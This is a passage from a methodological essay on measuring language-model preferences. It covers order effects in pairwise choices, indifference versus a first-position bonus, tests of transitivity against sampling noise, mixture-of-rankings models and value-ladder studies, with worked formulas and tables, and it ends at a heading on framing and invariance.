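Swapping the order of the two options in a forced choice often changes the answer, even though their content stays the same. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tests a model called JEV on comparisons from political science. Given the same 493 requests twice, JEV picked the same winner 98.6% of the time, but swapping the order changed the winner in about 9% of pairs. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which models chose between texts by people and texts by models. The share of items for which the model picked the same position in both orders ranged from 8% to 84% across runs, with a median of 40%.

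Position affects people's choices too. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), human participants choosing from a list of titles showed a stronger position effect than most of the models did.

*Fragile Preferences* (2025) distinguishes two ways a position effect can arise. A chooser with no clear preference may fall back on a fixed rule, such as always taking the first option. Or the position may distort a preference the chooser does have, so that she sometimes picks the option she likes less.

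### The indifference hypothesis

Mazeika and colleagues argue that language models use position to express indifference. They found that order effects became rarer as models grew, but even the leading models they tested sometimes gave the same letter in both orders of the options. In a small sample of pairs on which the models had no firm preference, GPT-4o often leaned towards A, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. They think a model with no preference settles on one letter as a placeholder because it still has to give an answer.

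Mazeika and colleagues' main example is a choice between money and a car. In both orders, GPT-4o chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. At $3,000, it answered A in both orders. Because the amount clearly affected its choice, they conclude that GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000.

They also fitted their value model to the choices with and without averaging over the two orders, and tested how well each version predicted held-out choices. Averaging markedly improved the predictions for a wide range of language models. It turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, which is how the value model represents a tie, so they consider the improvement strong evidence that "always A" means a tie.

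### A bonus for the first option

Now suppose that the model does have a preference, but its score for the first option also gets a constant bonus b. If X is worth u_X and Y is worth u_Y, then at temperature T

P(X when listed first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_X − u_Y + b) / T))

P(X when listed second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_X − u_Y − b) / T))

A negative b favours the second option. Buchanan and Foster include a term of this kind in their model of portfolio choice.

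At a temperature near zero, this model picks the first option in both orders whenever the gap in value is smaller than b. It would produce GPT-4o's answers if $3,000 is within b of the car's value, $10,000 is more than b above it, and $1,000 is more than b below it. The example therefore fits indifference and bias equally well, and GPT-4o might still value $3,000 somewhat more or less than the car.

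The improvement in fit doesn't distinguish indifference from bias either, because averaging over both orders also cancels most of the effect of a bonus for the first option. The decline with model size doesn't distinguish them, because the bonus would decide fewer pairs if larger models have wider gaps between their scores.

The explanations do differ in what they imply about the preference. Suppose that X is worth 1 more than Y, the bonus is 2 and the temperature is 1. The model picks X 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. Those rates average 61%, although without the bonus the model would pick X 73% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps:

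| Gap in value | Better option first | Better option second | Average | Without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| 2 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 88% |
| 3 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 95% |

Averaging the choice rates makes every preference look weaker than it is, while averaging the log-odds recovers the preference gap exactly. With a gap of 1, the log-odds of choosing X are 3 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, and their average is 1. Averaging the two choice rates gives 61%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.45. Buchanan and Foster use the log-odds method, which works well when researchers can read the model's scores.

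It works less well with sampled answers. In this example, a researcher who collects ten answers with X listed first has a 62% chance of seeing X all ten times, and the log-odds of 100% are infinite. She can instead fit a statistical model with a separate term for position. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of how people judge advertisements in chatbot answers, uses one that also allows for ties. The chances of choosing the first option, choosing the second and declaring a tie are in the proportions

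v₁e^δ : v₂ : ν√(v₁v₂e^δ)

where v₁ and v₂ are the strengths of the two options, δ is the position bonus and ν is the tendency to declare ties. If researchers offer a tie as an answer, this formula lets them estimate indifference and position bias separately.

The bonus for being listed first is easier to interpret in units of something the model prefers, such as a higher expected return. Buchanan and Foster estimated an average bonus of 1.38 for Qwen 3 14B and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen's scores also respond much more to expected return. Dividing each bonus by the effect of one percentage point of return shows that being listed first had the same effect as about 2.2 extra points of return for Qwen and 4.5 for Llama.

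### Telling the two apart

If a model uses position only to express indifference, the order of the options shouldn't matter when it clearly prefers one of them. If the first option gets a constant bonus, order still affects the model's answers even then. In the table, a model with a gap of 3 picks the better option in most answers under either order, but the rate drops from 99% to 73% when that option moves from first to second place.

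Buchanan and Foster collected data that can test this. They drew random pairs of portfolios, leaving out pairs where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. They measured the bonus for each pair and sorted the pairs into thirds by how hard the choice should be. For Llama 3.1 70B, the average bonus was 0.56 and differed by only 0.07 between thirds. The bonus was nearly as large for easy choices as for hard ones, so indifference alone can't explain it. For Gemma 2 9B, the average was 0.79 but differed by 0.90 between thirds, which is hard to reconcile with a constant bonus.

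The exact ties, where both options were the same portfolio, provide some support for the indifference hypothesis. Qwen 3 14B's results imply an average bonus of at least 7.6 for identical portfolios, compared with 1.38 for ordinary pairs. Ties seem to have strengthened its tendency to pick the first option, although repeating the same portfolio may have affected the answer by making the prompt unusual. Gemma 2 9B showed no clear increase.

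Both explanations predict that position will decide more choices as the options get closer in value, and it did. The seven open-weight models never picked the same slot in both orders when one portfolio was better on both counts. They did so for 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and for 42% of pairs designed to be equally attractive. (The main text of the paper says that the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical, but these figures from its appendix contradict that.)

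#### Offering a "no preference" answer

A more direct test is to let the model answer "equal". If it always picks the first option in a pair because it is indifferent, it should then answer "equal" in both orders. *Mind the Gap* found that, across 24 models, between 48% and 100% of answers about stated preferences were neutral when the question allowed it. This suggests that forced choices hide a lot of indecision, but not that this indecision causes position effects.

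Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the test in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*. Four models judged which of two summaries of a news article was better, with and without an "Equal" option. The summaries were similar in length and content, so near-ties should have been common. When the article came before the summaries, GPT-5-mini picked the same position for 27% of pairs, whichever order the summaries were in. With the "Equal" option, this fell to 13%, as the indifference hypothesis predicts. But for another 26% of pairs, GPT-5-mini now answered "Equal" in one order and chose a summary in the other. Position still affected its answers, but now often by changing whether it declared a tie.

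DeepSeek-V3.1's results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Under the same layout, it used "Equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs, yet the share of pairs where it picked the same slot twice rose from 53% to 70%.

If judges picked the same slot twice because they found the two summaries equal, those summaries should also be about as similar to each other as summaries rated "Equal" in both orders. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, pairs rated "Equal" twice averaged 0.893, compared with 0.865 for pairs where the judges chose a summary both times. In the forced choice, pairs where the judges picked the same slot twice averaged 0.876, barely above the 0.868 for pairs with a consistent winner. Zarei and colleagues still think that models fall back on position when they can't easily tell the summaries apart. The comparison doesn't rule this out, because text similarity is only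 a rough guide to whether two summaries are equally good.

Identical options provide a cleaner comparison. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) had three models compare responses on a five-step scale with a tie in the middle. When both responses were the same text, DeepSeek-V4-Flash declared a tie 96% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B nearly always did, so both models could recognise and report a tie. Yet across 500 ordinary comparisons, each run in both orders, both models leaned towards the second slot, by an average of 0.33 on a scale from −2 to 2. The position effect appeared mainly when the responses differed, which is the opposite of what the indifference hypothesis predicts.

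The third model, Nemotron, declared a tie for only 42% of identical pairs. It leaned towards the first slot by 0.92 on those pairs and by 0.89 on ordinary ones. This pattern is close to what a constant bonus for the first slot would produce.

A model that never declares a tie may still be indifferent, because some models avoid neutral answers even when a neutral answer is correct. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose "none of the above" for 61% of problems with no valid solution, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for only 3%. DeepSeek could be avoiding "Equal" in a similar way. The order of the options can also affect whether a model gives a neutral answer. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that, on 7.8% of questions, moving the answer options changed whether the model abstained.

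#### Making one option slightly better

Slightly improving one option could distinguish indifference from bias without offering a neutral answer. If GPT-4o is exactly indifferent between a car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car in both orders. Under the bonus model, it would do so only if the extra $100 were enough to overcome the bonus. Testing more amounts between $1,000 and $10,000 would show how wide the range is in which GPT-4o always picks A. A wide range would count against simple indifference, because GPT-4o can't value the car exactly the same as both $2,000 and $6,000 if it prefers $6,000 to $2,000.

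A wide range could also mean that cars and money are hard for the model to compare, like the traveller who can't decide between Paris and Rome even after someone adds a dollar to one trip. A further test could distinguish this from a constant bonus. Suppose that at a temperature near zero, GPT-4o picks $4,000 over $3,000 and $5,000 over $4,000, each in both orders. Under the bonus model, each step must be worth more than b, so $5,000 must be worth over 2b more than $3,000. The "always A" range is only 2b wide, so a constant bonus could not explain GPT-4o answering A in both orders when comparing the car with $3,000 and again with $5,000.

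Buchanan and Foster improved portfolios in small steps, but they averaged the results across the two option orders before analysing them, which removed the pattern this test needs.

#### Changing the topic or layout

A constant bonus for one position should favour that position whatever the question is about, but JEV's preference varied between studies. It slightly favoured the second option in one study and had almost no overall preference for either position in another, although swapping the options changed nearly the same share of its answers in both. In the second study, the changes towards each position must have largely cancelled out. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) also found that the strength of the position effect depended on which feature the model was judging.

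The layout of the prompt can reverse which slot a model favours. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot twice for 52% of pairs and the second slot twice for 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were 7% and 26%. Zarei and colleagues tested eight combinations of model and layout, and in seven of them the model favoured the slot next to the article. Neither a fixed placeholder letter nor a bonus that stays the same in every prompt can explain this.

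The evidence favours a bonus that varies with the model, the question and the layout. It also suggests that some models have an extra pull towards one slot when the options are exactly tied. GPT-4o's answers don't establish that it was indifferent between the car and $3,000, though it may well have been.

### What averaging over both orders hides

Researchers commonly pool results from the two option orders before estimating preferences. A model that always picks the first option then has a 50% rate for each option, the same as the coin-flipping model, even though whoever writes the question can decide the model's answer by ordering the options.

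Pooling can also make a real preference look like indifference, especially at low temperatures. With a gap of 1 and a bonus of 2, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 reduces the pooled rate from 61% to just over 50%. Without the bonus, the model would choose the better option 99% of the time at the lower temperature. Mazeika and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

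If every pair has the same bonus, pooling at least keeps stronger preferences above weaker ones. If the bonus varies between pairs, pooling may put a weaker preference above a stronger one. For example, a gap of 1 with no bonus gives a pooled rate of 73%, while a gap of 2 with a bonus of 4 gives only 56%.

Some researchers instead count only the items where the same option wins in both orders. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, this changed the share of wins for model-written text by 14.5 percentage points on average and by up to 42. But discarding the other items exaggerates preferences. With one answer per order, a gap of 1 and a temperature of 1, the better option wins 88% of the items that remain, compared with the true rate of 73%. The size of the bonus does not affect this result, because multiplying the odds from the two orders cancels the bonus but counts the gap twice.

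Reporting the rate for each order separately avoids these problems. A reader who sees 95% and 27% can tell that the model leans towards one option and that position has a large effect. The pooled rate of 61% could equally come from a model with a weak preference and no position effect.

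## Do contradictory choices remain once sampling noise is allowed for?

Mazeika and colleagues randomly sampled sets of three outcomes to measure how often language models choose in circles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Coin flips would give a circle in 25% of sets, because two of the eight possible combinations of answers are circular. The rate was below 1% for the largest models they tested.

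They also fitted a version of Thurstone's model in which some outcomes can be noisier than others. Each outcome X has its own variance σ²_X as well as a mean value μ_X, so

P(X over Y) = Φ((μ_X − μ_Y) / √(σ²_X + σ²_Y))

The larger the language model, the better these fitted values predicted which outcome it would favour in pairs left out of the fit.

How often circles appear depends partly on which outcomes researchers compare. Suppose a chooser with fixed values follows Luce's rule and answers each question once. If three evenly spaced options are far enough apart that each beats the next 95% of the time, the answers form a circle in about 0.5% of cases. If the options are close enough that each beats the next 62% of the time, the answers form a circle in 21% of cases. The chooser's values are equally stable in both cases. Mazeika and colleagues used such varied outcomes that many of their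 sets probably contained wide gaps.

Counting circular preferences also misses milder contradictions. A model might choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The majority choices rank A above B above C, but the rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the model to choose A over C at least 90% of the time.

Finding few violations does not prove transitivity either. Most statistical tests assume that choices are transitive, and *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) points out that failing to reject this assumption only means that there is not enough evidence against it. The paper proposes a test that can provide positive evidence for weak stochastic transitivity. An earlier method assumed that no pair has a choice probability of exactly one half, which may not hold for language models because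 they may be indifferent between many options.

### Testing for a single ranking

Chawla and colleagues tested the strong condition by giving seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. Two of the tasks, choosing the funnier of two jokes and choosing which of two people a runaway car should hit, had no correct answer. The car task came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment on driverless cars. The other two tasks were factual questions about which of two US cities has more people and which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

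Chawla and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and under four wordings, two of which included an instruction to play a role, such as a professional comedian. They labelled the items with random letters and sampled repeated answers to every prompt at each model's default temperature.

They then took every possible set of three items, 19,600 per task, and called the item with the highest overall win rate A and the lowest C. For each set they calculated

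shortfall = the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C), minus P(A over C)

and counted negative values as zero. In the example with rates of 90%, 90% and 70%, the shortfall is 20 percentage points.

Sampling noise produces some shortfall even when a model has a single ranking, because the measured rates differ a little from the true ones. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues used a *null model*, a simulation containing only one ranking and random noise. They started from each item's *Borda count*, its average win rate against the other 49 items. They then fitted a curve that turns the difference between two items' Borda counts into a choice probability. The curve could take any shape as long as it never fell and gave 50% for a difference of zero. They used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, each with as many answers per pair as the real data, and calculated the average shortfall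 in each set.

The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one for nearly every combination of model and task. Pooling the wordings and orders might have caused this, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each of the eight conditions, where the wording and order were fixed. The shortfall was larger than the null model predicted in all eight conditions for all 27 combinations of model and task they list.

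The excess varied widely. Its median across the eight conditions was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. About 3 points was typical. With this much data, even a negligible departure from a single ranking can be statistically significant.

### What else could cause the excess?

Sampling noise of the kind in the null model can't explain these results, and differences between the four wordings can't explain the excess within a single wording. A position effect could still contribute. In half of the eight conditions, the item with the lower number in the researchers' list always came first, and in the other half it came second. Suppose that, in a condition where it came first, X is worth 1 more than Y, Y is worth 1 more than Z, and the option shown first gets a bonus of 0.8. If the three items appear in the list in the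 order Z, X, Y, then at a temperature of 1 the model picks X over Y 86% of the time, Y over Z 55% and X over Z 77%. The strong condition requires at least 86% for X over Z, so a model with one fixed set of values fails the test. In the conditions with the opposite order, other sets of three items would fail in the same way.

Averaging over both orders removes the effect of a constant bonus. The main analysis did this, but it also pooled the four wordings. Averaging over both orders within each wording would remove the bonus's effect without pooling the wordings.

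The letters used as labels may also matter. According to the published procedure, the software draws two letters for each pair and keeps them for every wording, order and repeat. If a model tends to pick A over Q, the item labeled A has an advantage in all eight conditions, while other pairs get different letters and so different advantages. This bias could produce contradictions that remain despite both of the researchers' controls. Chawla and colleagues suggest that one could repeat the test with fixed labels, but they concentrated on wording and order. Drawing new letters for every answer would let the bias average out.

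A more basic objection concerns what the null model represents. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, in which each option has a value plus random noise, satisfy the strong condition. This holds when the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option, but it doesn't hold for the model Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which lets the variance differ between options.

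Suppose A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0. The standard deviation is 3 for A and 0.1 for the other two. The formula then gives these rates:

| Choice | Probability |
|---|---|
| A over B | 63% |
| B over C | almost 100% |
| A over C | 75% |

The strong condition requires A to beat C almost every time. It fails here because A's value is much noisier than the others, even though every option has a fixed average value. Chawla and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against a single ranking with equal noise across options, but they don't rule out the model in *Utility Engineering*.

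Majority circles would be stronger evidence against that model. Under it, the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time whatever the variances, so true choice rates can't form a circle. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chance will produce some circles among closely matched items, so one example picked from 19,600 sets doesn't test the model. Researchers would need to compare the total number of circles with the number expected under unequal noise.

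The curve based on Borda counts is also an approximation, and it works best when the items' values are close together. If the values are widely spread, the best items all have Borda counts near 1 and the worst near 0, so a large gap in value between two top items may produce only a tiny gap in their counts. The null model could then predict the wrong amount of noise. Running the test on simulated answers from a chooser with widely spread values would show how often it wrongly rejects a single ranking.

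*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) builds the null model differently. Jee and Shaw had eight models choose between pairs of films, with 20,000 comparisons per model. They compare the circles in the models' choices with those produced by coin flips and by a fitted Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's rule applied to pairs. But a fitted Bradley–Terry model treats every contradiction as random, so its simulated answers contain contradictions even if the real ones would recur every time. Jee and Shaw set the temperature to zero, so a language model could produce exactly as many circles as the simulation without any of them coming from sampling noise. Some could come from position effects, since they randomised the order of the films on every query.

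### Several rankings instead of one

Chawla and colleagues think the contradictions arise because a language model behaves *as if* its choices came from several rankings, each coherent by itself. They call this a "parliament of thoughts". Models learn from text by millions of people with incompatible values, and then from feedback by many raters.

Their statistical model draws one component, k, for each answer, with probability π_k. It then flips a coin with probability α_k, and otherwise follows Luce's rule using that component's own values:

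P(A over B) = sum over k of π_k × [α_k / 2 + (1 − α_k) × v_kA / (v_kA + v_kB)]

The coin flip is there because models sometimes decline to choose and say they are picking at random. The fit allows up to five components. Chawla and colleagues summarise the result as an effective number of components, which is 2 if two are equally common and about 1.4 if one accounts for 90% of the answers and the other for 10%.

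On the Moral Machine, the effective number of components ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. It was 2.57 for human answers, which came from many people. The most common human component (59% weight) corresponded to sparing children and pregnant women and sacrificing executives and criminals. Another (26%) corresponded to sparing doctors and executives instead. Gemma 4's single component resembled the first human component, with a rank correlation of 0.68.

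If several rankings cause the contradictions, models with more components should usually contradict themselves more. The match is poor:

| Model and task | Effective number of components | Excess shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Moral Machine | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Moral Machine | 3.86 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Moral Machine | 4.89 | 7.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 1.00 | 7.7 |
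| Qwen 2.5 14B, half-lives | 4.48 | 5.5 |

OLMo contradicted itself about as much on half-lives as DeepSeek did on the Moral Machine, yet the fit found only one component for OLMo. Whatever caused OLMo's contradictions, it was apparently not a mixture of rankings that this method could detect. (The shortfalls come from separate conditions and the component counts from pooled answers, so the two columns need not match exactly.)

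In most cases the mixture predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. Chawla and colleagues tested this by hiding all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, fitting the models to the rest and repeating the process for each fifth. But they compared the mixture only with single rankings that had equal noise variances. A single ranking with unequal variances or correlated noise might have made up some of the difference, and they acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated noise from several rankings.

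#### Contradictions about facts

City populations have only one correct ranking, but four of the seven models had an effective number of components above 2 on that task, including OLMo at 4.86. Several components can therefore arise without several sets of values. Chawla and colleagues call this "structured confusion", meaning persistent mistakes about particular items.

For example, in DeepSeek's answers, two components with a combined weight of 41% placed Denver third of the 50 cities, while the most common component placed it 41st. DeepSeek may just have been very uncertain about Denver's population. A statistical model with one ranking and a large variance for Denver could describe that uncertainty, much like option A in the example with unequal noise.

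Chawla and colleagues interpret the components on factual tasks as confusion and those on moral tasks as different value systems. The statistics alone don't justify treating the two kinds of task differently. A model could also be confused about moral dilemmas, for instance by giving inconsistent weight to a person's job and age. Gemma 3 12B had about two components on the Moral Machine, and neither clearly matched the main human ones. One spared pregnant women but sacrificed a child in a pushchair. A component that resembles a recognisable human outlook is better evidence of plural values than the number of components.

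#### Testing the mixture directly

When choices come from a mixture of rankings, the rates for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to no more than 2, a limit called the triangle inequality. No mixture could explain GPT-OSS's three rates in the example of the athlete, the executive and the old woman if they were all above two thirds. With up to five options, rates that satisfy the inequality for every set of three can always come from some mixture, so the inequality is a complete test. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* relied on this fact to test people's choices.

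Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, applied the same test, along with the weak condition, to 20 language models. They calculated the choice probabilities from the models' scores, so their data contained no sampling noise. The models chose between pairs of gambles drawn from sets of five, which came from experiments designed to provoke circular choices in people. Many models still showed substantial and systematic violations of transitivity. These contradictions must come from the scores, which changed from one pair of gambles to another in ways that no single ranking could explain.

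Song and colleagues repeated the calculation at ten temperatures, from 0.2 to 2. Temperature cannot change which of two options has the higher score, so the weak condition gives the same result at every temperature. The triangle inequality can give different results. Suppose A's score exceeds B's by 1, B's exceeds C's by 1, and C's exceeds A's by 1, each in its own prompt. At a temperature of 1, all three rates are 73% and add up to 2.19, which no mixture of rankings can produce. At a temperature of 2, the rates are 62% and add up to 1.87, which a mixture can produce. The scores are equally circular in both cases, so a model that satisfies the triangle inequality at a high temperature may do so only because noise has hidden the circularity.

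### Why separate questions can't reveal the ranking

Chawla and colleagues asked each question in a separate call, so no answer showed how the model would have answered the other questions at that moment. The only evidence about rankings was therefore the overall rate for each pair, and quite different mixtures of rankings can produce the same rates.

Suppose one model ranks the library first, the pool second and the park third half the time, and reverses that ranking the other half. A second model does the same with the pool first, the library second and the park third. A third model picks either option with equal probability every time. If each pair is asked about in a separate call, all three models choose each option 50% of the time, so more repeats won't distinguish them.

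Asking about all three pairs in one conversation could distinguish these models if a model keeps the same ranking throughout. The first model would always place the pool in the middle, and the second the library. The coin-flipping model would make circular choices in a quarter of conversations. Birnbaum's true-and-error model similarly uses the combinations of answers people give within a session, instead of one overall rate per question.

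In a shared conversation, however, the model can read its earlier answers, so it might choose the library over the park just to agree with them. Researchers could check for this by replacing an earlier answer with its opposite. If the later answers change to match, the agreement comes at least partly from the text. Song and colleagues also tested the effect of memory by showing 12 models a record of their last ten choices before each new one. But the record always contained whichever option had the higher probability, so the test couldn't show whether an occasional choice of the less likely option carries over to later answers.

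The idea of drawing a ranking is hard to take literally for a model that answers immediately. The prompt fixes its scores, and the only random step is the draw of the answer, so no earlier step could have selected one ranking over another. A model that reasons first can come closer, because its early reasoning might commit it to protecting the vulnerable, say, and its choice might follow from that. Chawla and colleagues didn't analyse the reasoning their models wrote, but they suggest doing so as an independent check. If the arguments in that reasoning predicted which component best fits an answer, the case for several rankings would be much stronger.

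With enough items, a statistical model can still identify a mixture from the overall rates if the mixture has the assumed form. Three items give only three rates, but a mixture of two Bradley–Terry rankings has five unknowns. Fifty items give 1,225 rates, and the five-component model has about 250 unknowns. Having more rates than unknowns still doesn't guarantee a unique solution. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes *strict* identifiability, where every set of rates has only one solution, from *generic* identifiability, which allows rare exceptions. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) uses the generic version for mixtures of two Bradley–Terry rankings. Neither kind shows that the choices came from such a mixture.

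Chawla and colleagues tested their method on data simulated from their own statistical model. The method recovered one, two or three components well but was less accurate with five, particularly for the rarer components. It also failed when most answers were coin flips, or when there were many components with similar rankings. The estimate of 4.89 for DeepSeek is close to the maximum of five, where the method is least reliable, so it is better evidence that a single ranking fits DeepSeek's answers poorly than that DeepSeek has five distinct rankings.

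### Value ladders

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar looked for contradictory choices between options that differ in a single respect. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three better and three worse versions of each. Each outcome and its six versions form a seven-step *ladder*. In one ladder, a person feels happy for ten minutes, and the steps run from "a faint flicker of contentment" to happiness more intense than any the person has ever known.

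They compared every step with the same 30 outside statements, such as one about saving an alligator from death. If a model prefers mild happiness to saving the alligator, it should also prefer great happiness to saving the alligator. The model's rate of choosing a step over a given statement should therefore never fall from one step to the next one up. Each pairing of a ladder with a statement gives a seven-point curve of these rates, so 100 ladders and 30 statements gave 3,000 curves per model.

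The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two. When two steps of a ladder appeared side by side, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the curves rose or stayed level at every step. GLM-4.5 Hybrid's curve for happiness against the alligator fell twice, between the third and fourth steps and between the sixth and seventh.

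A fall in the curve breaks the strong condition if the model prefers the higher step when it sees the two steps together. It creates a majority circle only if the rate also falls below one half. Suppose the model prefers the sixth step to the alligator 100% of the time but the seventh only 60% of the time. It still prefers both steps to the alligator, so its majority choices don't form a circle.

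#### How much of this is sampling noise?

Each rate came from 20 answers, ten in each order. If the answers had been independent draws, sampling noise would have caused many falls. When a model has a 50% chance of choosing each of two neighbouring steps over the outside statement, it chooses the higher step fewer times than the lower one in 44% of cases. If all seven steps had a 50% chance, only about one curve in 500 would have no falls.

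But the researchers set the temperature to zero, so the ten answers in each order were mostly identical, and ordinary sampling noise can't explain many of the falls. Small numerical differences between runs could explain a few falls where the two options were almost exactly tied, and perhaps more when the model reasoned before answering.

A constant position bonus wouldn't cause falls either. At a temperature of zero, a model with such a bonus would reject a low step in both orders, choose a middle step only when it appeared in the favoured position, and choose a high step in both orders. Its rate would rise from 0 to 50% to 100% from low steps to high ones. Unequal noise doesn't explain the falls at this temperature because almost no noise remains. The most likely explanation is that the wording of a step, or its combination with a particular outside statement, moved the scores in ways unrelated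 to how good the outcome was.

Some texts may have changed more than the intended property. The top step of the happiness ladder mentions involuntary laughter and tears, which a model might not treat as a pure improvement. Ajayi and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to check whether each step changed only the intended property. Of the 146 original ladders, 9 passed, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. They kept inconclusive ladders that passed two other checks, both requiring GPT-5.5 to put the steps in the intended order.

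#### Comparing 97.3% with 59.5%

The first percentage is the share of single answers that were right, and the second is the share of whole curves with no fall at any of six steps. If falls occurred independently, an 8% chance at each step would be enough to give 40% of the curves at least one fall. On the side-by-side questions, the models answered all 42 questions about a ladder correctly for only 54% of ladders. That is slightly below the 59.5% of curves that had no fall, although a single mistake in 42 answers fails the side-by-side test.

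For some models, then, the falls could come from steps that they also misjudged side by side. This doesn't explain the results for GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. It got 99% of the side-by-side answers right, and even if all its mistakes involved neighbouring steps, it would have misjudged neighbouring steps only about 3.5% of the time. But only 41.3% of its curves passed, which corresponds to a 14% chance of a fall at each step. One fixed value for each text can't explain both results, because GPT-5.4 usually picked the better step when it saw both, but often ordered them differently when it compared each with something else.

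The ladder results are compatible with the circle rate below 1% reported in *Utility Engineering*. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are deliberately close in value, so a small shift in the scores can reverse their order. The same shift would rarely reverse the order of two options as far apart as a kayak and an asteroid strike.

#### Flat curves

A curve also passes if it never rises. A model that chose the alligator over every level of happiness would get a perfect score, whether it cared very much about alligators or ignored the levels. Opus 4.6 had nearly flat average curves and also the highest score, with 80.1% of its curves passing when reasoning was on. It could tell the levels apart, since it picked the better one in 98.2% of side-by-side questions. But its score is hard to compare with that of a model whose preferences changed partway up more of the ladders, because that model's curves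 had more chances to fall.

To check whether the models responded to the steps at all, the researchers tested each curve for a rising trend. The trend was significant in 77.2% of curves on average, but in only 58.0% for Opus with reasoning on. These figures may be too high, because the test assumes the 20 answers are independent and most are near-copies.

The base version of GLM-4.5, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, had the lowest score, 10.1%. The researchers calculated its rates from token probabilities instead of counting answers. Two such rates are almost never exactly equal, so a tiny dip can make this model fail on a flat stretch where another model would pass. The method therefore explains part of the gap between this base model and the rest.

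Flat curves also complicate the comparison by subject. When the models reasoned, 89% of curves passed for ladders about life and species, compared with 39% for personal freedom. Noise changes more answers when the options are close, and a model may have a clear preference about saving lives but almost none about degrees of personal freedom. Simple noise therefore wouldn't spread the failures evenly across subjects, although Ajayi and colleagues argue that it would. There were also only four ladders about life and species and three about personal freedom.

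With reasoning off, the share of curves that passed rose from 25.3% for GPT-5.4 Nano to 54.1% for the larger Mini, then fell to 41.3% for the full model. Turning reasoning on raised all three rates by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Leaving out the flat curves would show whether these differences come from fewer contradictions or from fewer opportunities for contradiction.

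## Which rewordings should leave a preference unchanged?

A new wording that changes a model's choice is evidence against a stable preference only if both wordings posed the same choice. Decision theorists call the underlying principle *invariance*, which means that a preference between options should not depend on how someone describes them. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman consider invariance more basic than transitivity. Some theorists had given up transitivity to allow for regret, because an option's appeal may depend on what the chooser turned down to get it, but all of them accepted invariance.

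People often change their preference when the same options are reworded, as Tversky and Kahneman showed in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that threatened to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

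The two groups contained different people, so the experiment can't show which students would have changed their answer. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have switched.

Invariance applies to any two descriptions that the chooser would recognise as equivalent after some thought. In another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 150 people made two choices at once, one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these people, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% made the two opposite choices, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. The second combination is plainly better, and when 86 other people saw the combined figures, all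 of them chose it.

Researchers could run a similar check on a model by showing it two prompts together and asking whether they pose the same choice. A "yes" would make different answers to the two prompts harder to justify, though it wouldn't prove that the prompts are equivalent.

### What a description gives away

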